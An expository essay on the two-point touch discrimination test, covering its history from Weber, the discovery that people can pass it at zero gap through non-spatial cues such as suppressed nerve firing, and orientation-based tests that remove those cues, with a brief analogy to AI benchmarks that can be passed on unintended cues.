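# Passing a Test on the Wrong Cue: The Two-Point Touch Threshold and AI Capability Benchmarks

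## The two-point test and what it was meant to measure

Two-point discrimination (2PD) is a test of how finely a person can feel. The patient closes their eyes, and the examiner presses one or both tips of a caliper, or of a paperclip bent into a U, against the skin. The patient answers "one" or "two". The examiner then repeats this with the tips closer together until the patient can no longer tell one tip from two. The smallest gap that the patient still feels as two points is the two-point threshold. It is measured in millimetres, and a smaller number counts as finer touch.

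Clinics differ in how they do the test. Fujisaki, de Moraes and colleagues (2026) tested 984 healthy hands in São Paulo for *Normal Values for the Two-Point Discrimination Test for Fingers*. They started with the tips 10 mm apart and reduced the gap 1 mm at a time, mixing single and double touches at random and pressing just hard enough to blanch the skin. Thresholds were between 2 and 5 mm on every finger, most often 3 mm on the index and middle fingers and 4 mm on the others. The classic cut-off for a normal fingertip is 6 mm. *Dorsal Column Bedside Examination Test*, a bedside guide by Khoo, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), gives 8 to 12 mm for the palm. Thresholds on the back are much larger. *Sensorimotor representation in adolescents with idiopathic scoliosis compared with healthy controls*, by Çetin, Alaca and colleagues (2026), reports averages of 33 to 36 mm beside the spine in healthy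 adolescents, so two tips an inch apart would feel like one to many of them.

### Weber's reasoning, from threshold to nerve endings

Ernst Heinrich Weber, professor of anatomy at Leipzig, introduced the two-point test in a Latin treatise of 1834. His German summary of the next year, *Ueber den Tastsinn* ("On the Sense of Touch"), describes the observation that led him to it. When he touched people on the back with two rounded compass points an inch or more apart, the points seemed very close together. On the middle of the thigh or the upper arm, the two points could feel like one. People judged the gap best where the skin was richest in nerves, and Weber realized that he could use the gap to measure the fineness of touch anywhere on the body.

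He did so on himself and others, and published a list of the results in Paris lines, an old unit of about 2.26 mm. The threshold was 1 line (about 2 mm) at the fingertips, 5 (about 11 mm) at the middle of the palm, 24 (about 54 mm) over the lumbar vertebrae, and 30 (about 68 mm) on the upper arm and thigh. His fingertip and palm thresholds would count as normal in a clinic today.

Weber adjusted the compass until the person felt one touch and also could not tell whether the tips lay along the limb or across it. He had noticed that two touches about to merge feel like one elongated spot, whose long axis shows the direction of the compass. Clinicians later dropped the question about direction and usually ask only whether the person feels one touch or two. Some later researchers restored the question about direction.

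Weber's explanation was that people acquire, through long practice in touching things, a dim awareness of all the sensitive points in their skin. If many such points lie between the two tips, the gap seems wide; if few do, it seems narrow or vanishes. The perceived gap therefore depends on how densely the nerve endings are packed. Weber used the same reasoning to compare touch with sight. Two impressions on the retina can lie 150 times closer together than two on the fingertip before they merge, so he inferred that a small square of retina holds 150 times as many nerve endings as an equal square of fingertip skin. (He did not square the ratio of distances to get a ratio of areas, which would have given 22,500.) He inferred all this from behaviour. According to the encyclopedia entry *Weber, Ernst Heinrich*, anatomists identified the receptors of the skin only later, Meissner in 1852 and Krause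 in 1860.

The idea developed into a theory of "sensory circles", patches of skin that each belong to a single nerve fibre. Tawney (1895), in *The Perception of Two Points Not the Space-Threshold*, gives the rule that a person feels two points only if at least two untouched circles lie between the touched ones. Gustav Fechner, who founded the measurement of sensation as a discipline, called the distance needed to feel two points the *Raumschwelle*, or space-threshold.

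Modern textbooks make the same argument with different anatomy. A nerve fibre has a receptive field, the area of skin where a touch makes that fibre fire. The relevant fibres are the SA1 (slowly adapting type 1) afferents, which physiologists think carry fine spatial detail. Two points inside one receptive field should produce a single peak of nerve activity, so the person should say "one". If the points are far enough apart, they should produce two peaks with a quieter stretch between them, and the person should say "two". The threshold should therefore depend on the spacing of the receptive fields.

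That spacing is now known approximately. *Tactile Spatial Acuity from Childhood into Adulthood* (Peters, 2013) recounts how the Swedish physiologists Åke Vallbo and Roland Johansson recorded through the skin from nerve fibres in the hands of awake volunteers and estimated how densely the fibres supply the skin. *Two-Point Orientation Discrimination Versus the Traditional Two-Point Test for Tactile Spatial Acuity* (Tong, Mao and Goldreich, 2013) draws on such work and uses centre-to-centre distances for SA1 fields of 1.20 mm on the fingertip, 1.77 mm at the base of the finger, 3.53 mm on the palm and 5.00 mm on the forearm.

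Thresholds do rise from fingertip to palm to forearm, as the theory predicts. But the theory also implies a minimum gap that people can detect. If receptive fields on the fingertip are 1.2 mm apart, nobody should be able to tell two points from one at a gap of, say, 0.3 mm, however attentive they are. People can do this, which was the first strong sign that the test contains other cues to the answer.

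### Thresholds, guessing and bias

To see what such a result means, a reader needs a few ideas from psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on physical stimuli.

The same gap between two points can feel different from one trial to the next. Tawney set compass points 20 mm apart on the same spot of a colleague's forearm ten times, at intervals of about two minutes, with only the weight of the compass pressing. The colleague reported two clear points on some trials and one point on others, with intermediate reports of a line with two ends, a pair of points at right angles to the real ones, and a whole cluster. A threshold therefore has to be a statistical quantity, the gap at which a person answers correctly on some stated share of trials. A 75% threshold of 3 mm, for example, means that the person is right three times out of four when the tips are 3 mm apart.

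Some of those right answers will be lucky guesses. The *chance level* is the score that guessing earns on average, which is 50% when there are two possible answers and both are equally common. Patients can also reach clinical pass marks by guessing. Khoo and colleagues cite a recommendation to require seven correct answers out of ten at a given gap, and a patient who feels nothing and guesses will get seven or more about 17% of the time. A study of people exposed to methylmercury, *Characteristics of Abnormalities in Somatosensory Submodalities Observed in Residents Exposed to Methylmercury* (2023), required three correct answers in a row, which a patient who guesses will get one time in eight.

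*Response bias* is a person's readiness to answer "two" when unsure. It can give two patients with identical skin different thresholds. A patient who is keen to show that a nerve has healed, and so says "two" at every doubtful touch, will get a smaller threshold than one who waits until the two points are unmistakable. Real people do differ in this or a similar way. Two of Tawney's six observers often reported two points when he had touched them with one, while another seldom did. Examiners can detect this habit by mixing in single touches, as Mancini, Bauleo and colleagues (2014) did on a quarter of their trials in *Whole-Body Mapping of Spatial Acuity for Pain and Touch*.

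Procedure and practice also affect the measured threshold. In *A complementary role of intracortical inhibition in age-related tactile degradation* (2016), young adults averaged 1.7 mm on the index finger after three practice sessions. The 20-to-40-year-olds whom Fujisaki and colleagues tested averaged 3.2 mm on the same finger. Their nerve fibres are unlikely to have been nearly twice as far apart.

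A *two-interval forced choice* removes much of the bias. On every trial, the examiner touches the skin twice, once with one tip and once with both, in random order, and the person has to say which touch had two points. A tendency to say "two" doesn't help, because every trial contains exactly one two-point touch. Someone who guesses will still be right about 50% of the time.

If the examiner repeats this at many gaps and plots the percentage of correct answers against the gap, the result is a rising curve, the psychometric function. Tong and colleagues describe it with this formula:

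P(x) = γ + (1 − γ − δ) × (1 − 2^(−(x/a)^b))

Here x is the gap and P(x) is the share of correct answers. The lapse rate δ is the share of trials that people get wrong through inattention, even when the gap is huge; Tong and colleagues set it at 2%. The value a is the gap at which the curve is halfway between its lowest and highest points, and b sets how steeply the curve climbs. An invented person with γ = 0.5, a = 2 mm and b = 2 would be right on 50% of trials at zero gap, 74% at 2 mm and 95% at 4 mm.

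The remaining value, γ, is the share of correct answers when the two tips are pressed together, leaving no gap to perceive. If the test depends only on spatial acuity, γ should be 0.5, the score expected from guessing. A higher value means that people are using some other cue.

### What people have read from the number

Doctors and psychologists have used the two-point threshold to draw conclusions about much more than the skin. Hand surgeons use it to judge whether a cut nerve has grown back. The review *Treatment options for digital nerve injury* (2023) describes it as the most widely used outcome measure. *Comparison of Sensory Recovery between Random Pattern Flap and Axial Pattern Flap* (2025) sets out the Mackinnon–Dellon scale in full. On that scale, a threshold of 2 to 6 mm falls in the top grade, "complete recovery".

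In *Cast Or ePineural Suture for digital nerve injuries (COPS)*, Carlsson, von Kieseritzky and colleagues (2026) describe a planned trial in Stockholm that will randomly assign patients with a severed finger nerve to surgical repair and a cast or to a cast alone. The main outcome is the two-point threshold twelve months later, so the test will largely determine whether the operation is judged worth doing. Carlsson and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned the test's validity.

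Neurologists use the test to assess the dorsal columns, the tracts at the back of the spinal cord that carry fine touch and the sense of position to the brain. Çetin and colleagues treat the threshold as an indirect behavioural measure of how the cerebral cortex maps a region of the body. They found higher thresholds in adolescents with scoliosis at three of four sites on the back, and cautiously interpreted this as consistent with an altered map.

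In 1895 the German researcher Hermann Griesbach proposed using the compass to measure schoolchildren's mental fatigue, on the idea that a tired child would need a wider gap to feel two points. Alfred Binet, who later devised the first practical intelligence test, pursued the proposal with Victor Henri. Their 1898 book on intellectual fatigue included a chapter on Griesbach's work, according to the historical article *Can mental fatigue be measured by Weber's compass?* Others used the compass in classrooms, including at a grammar school in Lemberg, now Lviv. In the title of an 1899 paper in the *Psychological Review*, the American G. B. Germann called the method invalid as a measure of mental fatigue, but Binet was still publishing on it in 1905.

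### The question for touch and for AI

All of these uses assume that the threshold reflects a *target ability*, the ability a test is meant to measure. For 2PD, that is the spatial acuity of touch. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the target ability. The fatigue studies had an obvious validity problem, since even a perfect measure of a pupil's touch might reveal little about tiredness. With nerve repair, the concern is less obvious but more serious, because the threshold may partly reflect something other than touch acuity.

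One way to find out is to compare the score with a *criterion test*, an independent and more trusted measure of the same ability, much as one might check a written driving exam against an hour on the road. (Psychophysicists also speak of a person's "response criterion". They mean response bias, which has nothing to do with a criterion test.)

A test may contain a *non-target cue*, information that reveals the right answer without use of the target ability. Weber seems to have been aware of this problem. Peters reports that Weber told experimenters to use two points of the same material, shape and temperature, and to apply them at the same moment with the same force. If one tip were colder than the other, or landed slightly late, a person could correctly answer "two" without perceiving any distance between the points.

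AI developers compare models using their own tests, called *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark for understanding images might have a thousand photographs, each with a question and four possible answers, so that guessing earns 25%. A model that scores 70% is clearly using something that separates the right answers from the wrong ones. It may be using what the photographs show, or a pattern in the wording of the answers that it could use even with the photographs removed.

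A clinician with a caliper and a developer with a benchmark both need to know when a person or a model can earn a high score without the ability the test is supposed to measure. The comparison with touch is an analogy, and nothing about nerve fibres applies to software.

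## How the two-point test was found to give away other cues

Guy Tawney worked in Wilhelm Wundt's psychological institute at Leipzig, where Weber had taught. In his 1895 paper, he argued against Fechner's *Raumschwelle*, the idea that touch first becomes spatial when a person feels two points instead of one. He held that every touch is already spatial. A single needle-prick feels small or large, sharp or blunt, and a person who notices this has some sense of space well before the compass points are far enough apart to feel like two.

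To support this, Tawney asked six observers, including himself, to describe what they felt instead of just answering "one" or "two". He collected 667 descriptions of single sensations and 1,063 of double ones. When one tip touched the skin, observers tended to feel something small and sharp. When two tips near the threshold or beyond it produced a single sensation, observers more often described it as "large" and "blunt", or as a line. The descriptions varied a good deal between observers. One never felt lines, and two others felt them more often than anything else. But someone who honestly answered "one" could still have had some idea whether one tip or two had touched them.

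Earlier researchers had mostly treated these in-between sensations as a nuisance. At Tübingen, pupils of the physiologist Karl Vierordt counted an answer as right only if the person felt two points and placed them correctly, and everything else as wrong. Another researcher, Camerer, at first counted as right any sensation that seemed to come from something larger than a pinpoint. In some experiments he divided the "undecided" answers equally between right and wrong. The same patch of skin could therefore yield different thresholds depending on how researchers scored the answers.

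The sensation itself was unstable. In the ten trials at 20 mm described earlier, all on the forearm of Tawney's colleague G. M. Stratton, he felt two clear points only three times, and they seemed to be 15, 12 and 10 mm apart. On some of the other trials the sensation changed while the compass rested on his arm, once from two joined points to a single long blur. Similar trials on Henri and on Tawney himself gave much the same results. This instability makes a single answer very unreliable, but it doesn't show that people use a non-target cue, because a noisy test can still measure the right thing on average.

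Tawney complained that the compass makes touch look worse than it is. He thought the skin's sense of space "far more exact and far more regular" than the perception of two points, and he reported that people could tell a point from the edge of a visiting card on the forearm sooner than they could tell two points from one. Later researchers found that people can also score too well, for reasons unrelated to spatial acuity. The two complaints are compatible. A cautious person who is asked "Do you feel two?" may answer "one" and get no credit for what they noticed. If the examiner makes the same person choose between two touches, they will use everything they noticed, whether or not it has to do with space.

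In a longer German paper, *Ueber die Wahrnehmung zweier Punkte mittelst des Tastsinnes* ("On the Perception of Two Points by Means of the Sense of Touch"), Tawney tried to reproduce Weber's famous table of thresholds. He could get within 3 mm of Weber's figures only if he chose each time among three definitions of the threshold: the first gap that the person felt as two points, the gap at which the answers became consistent, or the mean of both. When he fixed one definition in advance, he almost never got Weber's number. On the trunk, upper arm and thigh, the threshold for one spot on one person sometimes varied by 5 to 10 mm. Tawney doubted that any one person had all the thresholds in the table.

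### Uneven contacts

Tawney also tried to remove stray sensations that might affect the answer. A tip that met the skin at a slant felt as if it were moving, so he used a compass with jointed legs that let both tips stand upright. Where he could, he let the compass rest on the skin under its own weight of 27.15 g, or about 13.6 g on each tip.

Equal weight did not guarantee equal sensations. On the shoulder blades, he pressed the inner tip so deeply that it seemed almost to wound the skin and rested the outer tip lightly, yet the person still felt the outer tip more strongly. A person might easily tell apart two touches of such different strength for reasons that have little to do with the distance between them. Tawney decided that the strength of the sensations mattered much less than their clarity. Later recordings from nerve fibres give a reason to doubt this.

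While comparing men and women at the University of Chicago, the psychologist Helen Thompson noticed that the two points could touch the skin unevenly. In *The Mental Traits of Sex* (1903), she reported two-point thresholds measured along and across the forearm. Along the arm, the women's thresholds ranged from 20 to 65 mm and the men's from 35 to 75 mm. Across the arm, both sexes had the same range, and the women had only a slight advantage.

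Thompson suspected that the crosswise test was hiding part of the difference. Because the forearm is curved, it is very difficult to set an instrument down across it so that both points land together and press equally hard. "Inequalities of time and pressure" were therefore more likely to help people in the crosswise test. She added a third cue, from the tendons under the skin. If the two points land on neighbouring tendons, a person who can tell the tendons apart can work out that there are two points. She called this an indirect judgment and did not regard it as pure skin discrimination.

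She didn't test this explanation by removing the cues, so it remains a suggestion. But its logic is sound and matters for any test. If everyone can use a non-target cue, people with poor acuity can use it to raise their scores, and a real difference in the target ability shrinks or disappears from the results.

Strength of touch was a problem again when Thompson asked people to compare the sizes of square cork blocks. The blocks were 10 to 20 mm wide and at first all weighed 20 g, so the smallest, with a quarter of the largest's area, put four times as much pressure on the skin. It felt so much heavier than the largest that people either called it the larger one or couldn't judge size at all. She then made the weights proportional to the areas, so that every block exerted the same pressure, but now the smallest felt lighter. This difference was less marked, so she went ahead, but she warned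 that the results were not entirely reliable.

She was attempting a *cue-matched control*, a version of a test in which the non-target cue is equal across the right and wrong answers. She could equalize the weight or the pressure, but neither made the blocks feel equally strong. She concluded that someone would first have to find out which weights felt equal on which areas.

By 1918 psychologists were studying performance below the threshold. That year Cora Friedline published *The Discrimination of Cutaneous Patterns below the Two-Point Limen* in the *American Journal of Psychology*. "Limen" is an older word for threshold, and cutaneous patterns are patterns on the skin. If people can tell such patterns apart at gaps too small to feel like two points, then the gap at which they start to say "two" is not the limit of what they can detect. They might be detecting finer spatial detail, as Tawney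 would have expected, or something that is not spatial at all.

### A score of 80% with no gap

K. O. Johnson and J. R. Phillips separated these possibilities in 1981 by removing the gap. Tong's 2014 doctoral thesis, *An Investigation of Peripheral Factors Affecting the Spatial Perception*, describes their procedure. Each trial was a two-interval forced choice between a single touch and a double touch. Johnson and Phillips varied the distance between the two points down to zero, where the tips touched each other. A machine applied the tips less than 2 milliseconds apart. With the tips together, people still picked the double touch about 80% of the time on the fingertip.

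This is a *zero-signal run*, a test with the target information removed. If the test is valid, people should score at chance on it, which here is 50%. A person who knew the answer on 60% of trials and guessed on the rest would score 80%, so the people in this experiment were getting a lot of information from another source.

A high score with the two tips in contact can't have come from feeling a gap, because the tips leave no untouched skin between them and are far too close together to produce two separate peaks of activity in the SA1 fibres. Response bias can't explain a high score in a forced choice either.

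Some other difference between the touches must have revealed the answer, but the experiment doesn't identify it. The difference could still be spatial, because two tips side by side are a little wider than one, and a person might feel the extra width. Showing that the cue is non-spatial would require ruling out width separately.

A score like this also distorts the threshold. If the invented person in the previous section scored 80% at zero gap instead of 50%, with nothing else in the formula changed, their share of right answers would rise from 74% to 89% at 2 mm, but only from 95% to 97% at 4 mm. The two curves differ most at small gaps, where an examiner is trying to measure fine acuity, and nearly meet at wide gaps, where the points are easy to feel. The higher curve never falls to 75%, so this person has no threshold if a researcher defines it as the gap for 75% correct.

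Johnson and Phillips tested only the fingertip. Tong and colleagues later compared the two-point test with a test of orientation and found two-point scores above chance at zero gap on the base of the finger, the palm and the forearm as well.

Both experiments used pairs of touches, whereas a clinician usually gives one touch at a time and asks "one or two?". Tong and colleagues accept that this difference matters, because a person who can compare two touches directly may quickly notice that they differ in some way other than the number of points. A clinical examiner can tell the patient to answer "two" only when they clearly feel two separate points, and a patient who does so may ignore the other cues. The paper cites a study of this kind in which untrained people had an average threshold of about 1.6 mm on the right index finger. In the paper's own paired test, people were right about 85%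 of the time at that gap. Tong and colleagues suspect that the 1.6 mm threshold mainly reflects spatial acuity.

So a clinical threshold may still be useful despite the 80% score. But the instruction only works if patients follow it, and single touches bring back the response bias that a forced choice removes.

### Fewer impulses from two points than from one

The leading explanation for the 80% score is the *magnitude cue*, a difference in total nerve activity. Two points separated by a very small gap produce less activity than one point.

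The main evidence comes from recordings in rhesus monkeys. Vega-Bermudez and Johnson (1999), in *Surround suppression in the responses of primate SA1 and RA mechanoreceptive afferents*, studied 24 SA1 fibres and 26 touch fibres of a second type, RA (rapidly adapting). They lowered an array of fine, separately controlled probes onto the whole pad of a finger, then pushed one to seven of the probes in by a further tenth of a millimetre and recorded how fast the fibre fired.

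Each additional probe reduced the response of the SA1 fibres by 24% on average. The reductions compound, so two probes should produce 76% of the response to one, three probes 58%, and seven probes about 19%. When Vega-Bermudez and Johnson pushed in seven probes, the fibres fired at 20% of the rate that one probe evoked at their most sensitive spot. The response of the RA fibres fell by 12% with each additional probe, and seven probes produced 40% of the response to one.

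This effect is called surround suppression. An SA1 fibre responds most strongly to a spot that stands out from its surroundings, such as the sharp dent a single probe makes in the skin. If a second probe pushes down the skin next to it, the first dent stands out less, and the fibre fires less even though the first probe is just as deep. The effect arises at the nerve ending, before the signal reaches any other nerve cell. Tong attributes it mainly to skin mechanics, while Tong and colleagues leave open that branches of the same fibre may interfere with one another.

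There is some reason to think human fibres behave the same way, though they might not. Vega-Bermudez and Johnson also measured how far skin gives way under a given force, and found the same results in humans and monkeys.

Later accounts give different numbers for the size of the suppression with two points. Tong and colleagues give two in the same paper, "about 30% fewer" impulses in the text and 88% of the firing rate, a drop of 12%, in a caption. They refer to different things:

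- The 30% figure is for a point exactly on the centre of a fibre's receptive field, where the fibre is most responsive. If a second point is added 1 mm away, the fibre fires about 30% fewer impulses than it did to the first point alone.
- The 88% figure is an average for two points 1 mm apart. Tong gives it as 88.5% of the impulses that a single point near the centre evokes. This average presumably includes pairs in which neither point is on the centre, where according to Tong and colleagues the suppression is weaker.

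The 24% that Vega-Bermudez and Johnson report is a third measure, the average loss per probe across one to seven probes. All three figures are reductions in activity, so with very close points, a person who noticed only which touch produced less activity could pick out the double one.

At wide gaps the cue reverses, and the double touch becomes the stronger one. Two points 1 cm apart are too far apart to suppress each other, and they excite about twice as many fibres as one point does. Tong and colleagues therefore expect about twice as many impulses in total, though they inferred this from the anatomy and did not measure it.

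Tong's thesis has a formula that covers the range in between. If p₁ and p₂ are a fibre's responses to each point alone, its response to both together is

R = (p₁ + p₂) / A

where A depends on the gap. Tong sets A at 2.25 for gaps up to 1 mm, and lets it fall to 2 at a gap of 2 mm and to 1 at 3 mm, where the interaction stops. Across an evenly supplied patch of skin, each point alone produces the same total number of impulses, so the total for two points is 2/A times the total for one. This gives 0.89 times as many impulses at 1 mm, the same number at 2 mm and twice as many at 3 mm.

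On these figures, the total gives no cue when the points are about 2 mm apart, so Tong and colleagues' statement that the test apparently has magnitude cues at all separations seems slightly too strong. This crossing point is approximate, because it depends on how Tong filled in values between a few measurements. Receptive fields on the fingertip are also less than 2 mm apart, so people may be able to feel the gap itself at that separation.

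Tong used the formula to check whether suppression could produce scores above chance at zero gap. He simulated patches of skin with realistic receptive fields, randomly varied each fibre's firing, and gave the results to an *ideal observer*, a program that makes the best possible use of its input. For each pair of simulated touches, the program calculated which was more likely to have two points. With suppression in the model, the program scored above 50% on all four skin sites, even as the gap shrank to zero. When Tong adjusted the model so that two close points produced the same response as one, the score fell to chance.

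The simulation shows that the nerve signals contain enough information, but not that people use it, because the ideal observer interprets touch far better than people do. In the simpler task of locating a single point on the fingertip, human errors were about 30 times as large as the model's, even when the model included extra noise to imitate the brain. The simulation also predicted that the advantage at zero gap would be smaller on the forearm than on the fingertip, but Tong and colleagues found no significant difference between the sites in people.

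It is also unclear how people could use the cue. Noticing that one touch is weaker helps only if you know that the weaker touch is the double one, and Tong and colleagues never told their participants whether they were right. Someone who assumed the reverse would score well below 50%. Tawney's tables offer a possible explanation, because his observers tended to call one point sharp and two close points blunt. People could naturally guess that the blunter touch had more points. If so, they may experience the difference in nerve activity as a difference in sharpness, without ever thinking about the strength of the touch.

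### Timing and width

Thompson, like Weber before her, worried that one tip might land before the other. Tong and colleagues report that people can detect delays between touches as short as about 10 milliseconds.

A slight tilt of the caliper can produce such a delay. Suppose, for illustration, that an examiner lowers it at an unhurried 5 cm per second. If one tip is half a millimetre ahead of the other, it lands 10 milliseconds early. With the tips 20 mm apart, as they might be on the forearm, this takes a tilt of only about one and a half degrees, and nobody can keep a caliper within that angle every time. With the tips 2 mm apart, it takes a tilt of more than 14 degrees. Timing is therefore likely to be a bigger problem on the arm and back, where examiners use wide gaps, than on the fingertip.

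Timing can't be the main explanation for the result at zero gap. The machine that Johnson and Phillips used kept the delay under 2 milliseconds, far below what people can detect, and the score was still about 80%. Timing may well give people some extra help in a hand-held test.

In 1995, J. C. Stevens and M. Q. Patterson proposed instead that two tips side by side feel longer than one. This explanation fits Tawney's finding that touches from two tips often felt like a line. It would also make the cue spatial, though still not the perception of two points.

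Tong and colleagues used Stevens and Patterson's own measurements to argue against the idea that people were detecting a difference in length. In an experiment with raised edges, the average adult could tell two lengths apart on the fingertip with 71% accuracy when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9 mm. Tong and colleagues' caliper tips were each about 0.25 mm wide, so two tips touching were only 0.25 mm longer than one. People are very unlikely to feel so small a difference on the fingertip, and even less likely to feel it on the palm or forearm, where the receptive fields are further apart. Yet they also scored above chance on the palm and forearm.

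That is a good argument about thin tips, but by the same reasoning a length cue should appear once each tip is about 0.8 mm wide. Stevens and Patterson used tips 0.44 mm wide, and some of their participants could judge the direction of a pair of points even with the tips closed. Tong and colleagues think the width of the tips may be the reason. The wire of an ordinary paperclip is close to a millimetre thick, so a doctor who tests a fingertip with a bent paperclip may be giving the patient a length cue on top of the others.

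### An objection from the cortex

Some researchers doubt that people use the magnitude cue at all. Impulses from the skin's nerve fibres pass through several stages before they reach the cortex, and the difference in their number might be lost on the way. *Tactile Acuity Charts* (Bruns, Camargo and colleagues, 2014) accepts that the cue exists in the nerves, but cites studies of large groups of cells in the cortex that found "little evidence for differences in the magnitude of response" between one point and two. These studies found that the responses to two nearby points interact in complicated ways that depend on the distance between them. If the brain doesn't receive a weaker signal from two points than from one, a simple comparison of strength can't explain how people pass the test.

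The evidence for this is fairly indirect. One of the two studies that *Tactile Acuity Charts* cites recorded activity in the visual cortex of cats, using small spots of light instead of touches. The other, by Hubert Dinse and Dirk Jancke, compared vision with touch and reported similar interactions in both. Dinse is also an author of *Tactile Acuity Charts*, so the objection comes partly from the group that produced the data.

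Recordings from monkeys complicate this further. *Study of single and multidigit activation in monkey somatosensory cortex* describes earlier work on an illusion called funneling, in which a person touched at two places feels one touch between them. In squirrel monkeys, two such touches produced a single patch of activity in the touch area of the cortex, between where the patches for each touch alone would have been. This activity was stronger than the response to either touch alone. So the strength of the cortical response can depend on whether there are one or two touches, at least under some conditions. But a single SA1 fibre responds more weakly to two very close points than to one, which is the reverse of this result, so this work doesn't confirm the magnitude account either.

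The magnitude cue remains the best-supported explanation, because Vega-Bermudez and Johnson measured suppression directly in touch fibres and Tong's simulation shows that this suppression would be enough. Researchers have not settled how the brain reads the cue, but the case against the two-point test doesn't depend on the answer, since people scored 80% with no gap to feel.

Most of the people who discovered the test's other cues were psychologists and neuroscientists. Tawney and Thompson worked in psychology laboratories, Johnson and his colleagues published their recordings and experiments in the *Journal of Neurophysiology*, and Tong did his doctorate in a department of psychology, neuroscience and behaviour. Neurologists and hand surgeons, who relied on the test daily, contributed less. They had some chance to hear about the problem, because Johnson and R. W. Van Boven published related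 work in the medical journals *Brain* and *Neurology* in 1994.

In a short review, *The Two-Point Threshold*, the psychologist James Craig and Johnson (2000) point out that people have difficulty deciding when to say "two", that results vary extremely both between people and within the same person, and that people can tell two points from one at separations well below their threshold. They conclude that the threshold is an inadequate measure of how the nervous system handles spatial detail, and that several newer methods may do better. The review's full title ends with "Not a Measure of Tactile Spatial Resolution", which resembles the title of Tawney's paper from 105 years earlier, *The Perception of Two Points Not the Space-Threshold*.

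## Orientation tests that removed the cues, and why clinics kept the old test

One tip and two tips differ in the strength of the nerve response and, with a hand-held caliper, often in timing as well. Researchers who wanted a cleaner test therefore looked for two touches that involve the same amount of contact, applied in the same way, and differ only in how the contact is arranged on the skin. Someone who notices only how strong a touch is, or that part of it came late, then has to guess.

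### Ridges and grooves

The *grating orientation test* uses small plastic domes, each cut with parallel ridges and grooves of equal width. The examiner presses a dome against the fingertip with the grooves running either along the finger or across it, and the person says which. Turning the dome by 90 degrees leaves the amount of ridge against the skin about the same, so the nerve fibres should respond equally strongly on average, and only the pattern of their response changes.

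*Tactile Acuity Charts* describes a test that used eight domes with grooves from 0.35 to 3 mm wide. Examiners pressed each dome 1 to 1.5 mm into the skin for about a second, 20 times, with the two orientations in random order, and told people to guess if they were unsure. They started with the widest grooves and worked down until the answers were close to chance, or below 75% correct on two domes in a row. The threshold is the groove width at which the person would be right 75% of the time. Someone who scored 85% at 1.5 mm and 65% at 1.2 mm would have a threshold of 1.35 mm.

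Many touch researchers treat this test as the gold standard, and 2PD is usually validated against it. It may still contain a small unintended cue. *A quantitative method for determining spatial discriminative capacity* (Zhang, Tannan and colleagues, 2008) mentions the objection that the finger pad is not equally sensitive in all directions, so one orientation might feel stronger than the other. This objection has an anatomical basis. Tong and colleagues cite recordings in which most receptive fields on the fingers and palm were elongated, and about two-thirds of the elongated ones ran lengthwise.

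The domes are also less practical than a caliper. Each groove width needs its own dome, and a patient with nerve damage may be unable to feel even the widest grooves in the set.

### The same caliper, turned

Tong, Mao and Goldreich wanted to apply the logic of the grating test using a tool clinicians already had. In their test, *two-point orientation discrimination* (2POD), every touch has two points. The examiner sets the gap between the tips and touches the skin twice, once with the tips in line with the arm and once with the tips across it, in random order. The person says whether the crosswise touch came first or second. The examiner repeats the test at other gaps.

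Both touches in the orientation task use two tips the same distance apart, so any suppression of the nerve response should affect them equally. Tong confirmed this in a simulation, where suppression did not change performance on the task. If one tip lands late, the person may notice that there are two tips, but they already know this, so it doesn't help them judge the orientation.

The caliper tips were about 0.25 mm wide and 0.5 mm thick, so when closed they formed a 0.5 mm square, which feels the same after a quarter turn. 2POD therefore allows a zero-signal run, on which people should score 50% if the test is valid.

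Tong and colleagues gave 24 healthy adults aged 18 to 26 both tests on the index fingertip, the base of the finger, the palm and the forearm. Each person did 50 trials per test at each site, 400 in all. Half the participants began with 2PD and half with 2POD. The examiner held the caliper by hand, as a clinician would. A box hid the arm from view, and a hiss from loudspeakers covered the sound of the caliper being adjusted, which could have been another cue.

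A computer program chose the gap for each trial. It started with 500,000 possible psychometric functions, each with its own values of γ, *a* and *b* in the formula given earlier. After every answer it updated the probability of each one and picked the gap that should narrow down the possibilities most. This is efficient, but people did different numbers of trials at zero gap as a result.

The program also provided a check on attention. For each block of 50 trials, Tong and colleagues calculated

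BF = 0.5⁵⁰ / (average probability of the same answers across all the curves)

The numerator is the probability of getting that exact series of right and wrong answers by guessing every time. If the ratio rounded to 1 or more in any block, the researchers discarded all of that person's data, which removed five people and left 19. This exclusion is unlikely to have created the difference between the tests, since the same rule applied to both, but the results come only from people who were concentrating throughout.

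### What happened at zero gap

At zero gap, the average 2PD score was significantly above 50% at all four sites, while the average 2POD score did not differ significantly from 50% at any of them.

With the tips closed at the base of the finger, one participant picked the double touch on 21 of 25 trials (84%) in the two-point test. Someone guessing would do that well only about once in 2,200 attempts. But in the orientation test, the same person was right on 6 of 13 trials with the tips closed (46%), which is as close to half as 13 trials allow.

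Thirteen trials are too few to prove that a person is guessing. Someone whose true accuracy was 70% would still get six or fewer right about 6% of the time. The evidence that 2POD falls to chance comes from the whole group's results at four sites.

On 2PD, only 5 of the 19 participants had a 75% threshold at every site. Unintended cues let the other 14 answer correctly more than 75% of the time at one or more sites even with the tips closed, so no threshold could be measured there. On 2POD, 15 of the 19 had a threshold at every site. Across all sites, 2PD gave a usable threshold in 53 of 76 blocks and 2POD in 72.

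A zero-signal run can only reveal cues that are still present when the signal is gone. Helen Thompson suspected that the tips touched unevenly when she tested across the curve of the forearm, and this unevenness should grow as the tips move apart. In 2POD, a person might learn that the uneven touch is usually the crosswise one. This cue disappears when the tips are closed, so a score of 50% at zero gap doesn't rule it out at 30 mm.

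Tong and colleagues recommend setting the tips diagonally, leaning 45 degrees to one side or the other. This should remove most of this problem, although they propose it for other reasons. Both diagonals cross the curve of the arm at the same angle and lie at the same angle to the elongated receptive fields. They also leave room for wider gaps on a narrow finger.

### Where the two tests agree

At wide gaps, the two tests gave nearly the same results. Tong and colleagues could measure a 95% threshold, the gap at which a person is right 95% of the time, in every block of both tests, and the 2PD and 2POD thresholds did not differ significantly. The two-point test is therefore less contaminated when the trials are easier, presumably because people can feel the points separately and use the spatial pattern, so the other cues add little.

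"Not significantly different" is weaker than "the same", however. The p-value was 0.065, close to the usual cut-off of 0.05, in a sample of only 19. The formula also suggests that some contamination should remain. The invented person from the first section, with γ = 0.5, *a* = 2 mm and *b* = 2, has a 95% threshold of 4.0 mm. If that person scored 80% at zero gap and nothing else changed, the threshold would be 3.2 mm.

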